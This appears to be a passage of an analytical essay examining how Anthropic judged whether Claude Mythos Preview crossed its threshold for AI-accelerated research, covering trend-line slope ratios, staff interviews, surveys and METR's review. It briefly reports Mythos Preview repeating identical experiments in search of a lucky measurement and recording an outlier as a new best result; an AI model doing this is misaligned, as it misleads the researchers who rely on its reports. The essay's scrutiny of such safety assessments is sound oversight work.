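Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

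Anthropic then kept the best score for each of its own models and dropped any model that did not set a new company record. It fitted two straight lines to the remaining scores, placing the break between them at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

With the break placed at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break placed at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the break hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because the later slope then covers about two months instead of more than four.

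A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose a laboratory has gained a steady 15 points a year, and then releases one model that scores 6 points above its trend. If the later line runs from the old trend at the break to the new model, the slope ratio is

slope ratio = 1 + jump ÷ (old slope × years since the break)

| Time between the break and the new model | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
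|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51 | 3.4 |
| 4.8 months | 30 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 27 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 21 | 1.4 |

The laboratory and its scores are the same in every row. Any break less than 4.8 months before the new model puts the ratio above 2, and any earlier break puts it below. Anthropic's lines are fitted to several models, so they do not follow this formula exactly, but one unusually high score has the same effect on them. The ratio is therefore a poor test of whether progress has doubled. Epoch AI estimated the date of the bend in the public trend from the data, whereas Anthropic placed its three breaks at its latest models. How far Mythos Preview stood above the old trend would be a more stable measure, though it would not show whether the faster pace will last, which Anthropic did not know either.

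The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could show how capable it was. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and it considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to confirm that the ratio was relatively stable, but it reports in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes. The evidence that a bend exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

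Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether Mythos Preview's departure from the trend was unusual. This test is useful because a method that found a bend at every new release would be worthless.

The ratio also doesn't match the April rule because the earlier slope it uses as a baseline may already include some speedup from AI. That slope runs up to a break in late 2025 or early 2026, when Anthropic's engineers had been using Claude Code for months. If AI had already raised the average pace over that earlier period by 10%, Anthropic's lowest ratio of 1.86 would become 2.05 against a no-AI rate, which is above the doubling threshold.

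### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its pace had risen but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. People can more easily judge whether AI helped with a particular advance than estimate how much they would have done in a month without it. The models available then were also weaker than Mythos Preview, which makes the answers more believable.

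But an advance can be a human idea and still arrive sooner because of AI. Suppose an idea would take a year to develop without AI, and coding agents cut that to eight months by writing the code and fixing failed experiments. The researchers could truthfully describe the idea as their own, although AI had made the project 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's rule covers the automation of engineering as well as research, so this help should count. The interviews would have to establish when the advance would have come without AI, which people are poor at judging.

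Outsiders cannot check this evidence. Anthropic withheld the details of the advances because the research is commercially sensitive, and it acknowledged that the interviews were the evidence it could least support publicly. It gave external reviewers more detail, but its published summary of their work covers the model's abilities and includes no conclusion about where the advances came from.

Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is retrospective. Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself from the start, so if AI caused the bend, earlier models were responsible. That is correct, but it isn't evidence that the bend had another cause. If earlier models had doubled the pace, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold without noticing. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and its effect on research could only appear in the scores of later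 models. This delay is a serious problem for a threshold that Anthropic wants to trigger early in a feedback loop.

The third reason was that productivity and the pace of progress do not rise by the same factor. Anthropic converted its staff's reported fourfold productivity uplift into a progress multiplier below 2 but, as Kwa has pointed out, has not published its method. This argument also concerns a different period from the bend. The staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview. Their reports are relevant to how fast Anthropic would build its next models, but they provide little evidence of how much older models had helped to build Mythos Preview.

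Finally, Anthropic followed up on several staff reports, from the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time, it found that the contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't often make discoveries independently, but weaker evidence that it isn't speeding up research. A model that reliably carries out someone else's plan still saves labour, and many small savings could add up. Anthropic acknowledges that it examined only positive claims, which introduces some selection bias. Reviewing those claims can correct exaggerations, but it misses any contributions that nobody noticed.

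These reasons make it less likely that AI caused most of the bend, as does Todd's suggestion that Mythos Preview came from an unusually large training run. But none of them shows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which is the rate its threshold refers to.

### The judgement behind the decision

Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. From talking to employees and watching their work, the officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic considers this judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to others.

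Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer provide evidence that a model was far from the safety threshold. In an outside test based on an unpublished machine-learning project, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement them.

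Anthropic relied instead on examples of the model's poor research judgement. After optimising some code in one session, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as a new best result. In another session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

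However, a model could double researchers' pace without replacing them. Anthropic considered this possibility and called it unlikely by default. Because so much talent and compute already goes into improving models, it expected a dramatic acceleration to require either very broad abilities or extreme and obvious strengths in a few important areas. That may well be right for a doubling, but the argument concerns the abilities AI would need and includes no estimate of the pace of research with or without AI. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

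### When no speed-up is visible

Anthropic treats its trend as a way to rule out acceleration by AI. It argues that if the overall pace has not risen, "we can be reasonably sure" that AI has not raised it. This follows only if the no-AI rate has not fallen. If research has become harder, AI's contribution could offset the slowdown and leave the trend flat.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's record-setting models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. If that rate continues but would have been 10 points a year without AI's help, AI has made progress 1.36 times as fast. If it would have been 6.8, AI has doubled progress, and Anthropic would have met the April rule's condition on the pace of progress even though its chart showed a straight line.

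Whether the no-AI rate falls depends on whether extra staff and chips can make up for harder problems. A company that expands as quickly as Anthropic may be able to keep the rate from falling, which would make the inference sound. But Anthropic assumes diminishing returns when it explains why doubling productivity would not double progress, so it should allow for them here too. Uplift-based estimates in ECI points give factors of 1.2 to 1.8 for a period when the public trend was nearly straight, so the rule can plausibly fail by a wide margin.

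Failing to detect a speed-up also doesn't show that there was none. Over six months, Anthropic's old trend would add 6.8 points, and a pace 30% faster would add 8.8. The 2-point difference is smaller than the error on a single recent score in the public index. With only a handful of record-setting models, Anthropic could miss an acceleration of that size for a year or more.

In its July revision, Anthropic decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset AI's growing contribution, so progress need not accelerate. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define.

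The revision makes a flat trend much better evidence that Anthropic is below its threshold, because a flat pace no longer counts as crossing it. But a flat trend still doesn't show that AI contributes little, since a laboratory could depend on AI for most of its progress and remain below the threshold. If the no-AI rate then stopped falling while AI kept improving, progress would start to speed up, and a company that watched only the overall trend would have had little warning.

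### Claude Opus 4.7 and the choice of trend line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and compared its score with a single line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above this line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace. Because Mythos Preview had already scored higher, Opus 4.7 did not set a company record and did not affect the slope ratio.

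Opus 4.7 was therefore no sign that Anthropic's models as a whole were improving faster. This fits the idea that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump from a larger model. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had had access to Mythos Preview for less than two months when Opus 4.7 came out. Most of the work on Opus 4.7 may have been finished before they got access.

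Anthropic sensibly left Mythos Preview out of the trend line, because including it would have raised the trend that Anthropic was testing against. The same choice arises with each new model. Suppose Anthropic's best model gains 20 points over the following year. That is 1.5 times the old pace of 13.6 points a year, but only 0.7 times the pace of 28.8 that Anthropic measured after the break at Opus 4.5. If Anthropic attributed the faster pace to human research and adopted it as the reference, a doubling would require nearly 58 points a year.

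METR avoided this problem in its October assessment because its reference period ended before Opus 4.5 or Mythos Preview came out. Its ratio of 1.9 is just under the threshold, but this is an observed speed-up, so it does not show whether Anthropic is progressing at twice its no-AI rate.

### METR's review of the February risk report

METR had already examined an earlier version of Anthropic's case. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. In a May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

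Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer matters more in a small survey, which is also a weakness of the later survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview.

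METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. This criticism matters more for the no-AI baseline. A company that looks only for a model able to replace its researchers could miss a large speedup while researchers still do part of the work. Anthropic did discuss this possibility in April, when it assessed Mythos Preview, but rejected it mainly because of its general expectation about what a doubling would require.

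METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Such evidence works well for ruling out full automation, which people would notice, but a rise in the pace of research from 1.3 to 1.8 times the no-AI rate would be much easier to miss.

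METR recommended running larger surveys with better framing and more detailed answer options, and collecting other evidence that could give earlier warning. It also prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.
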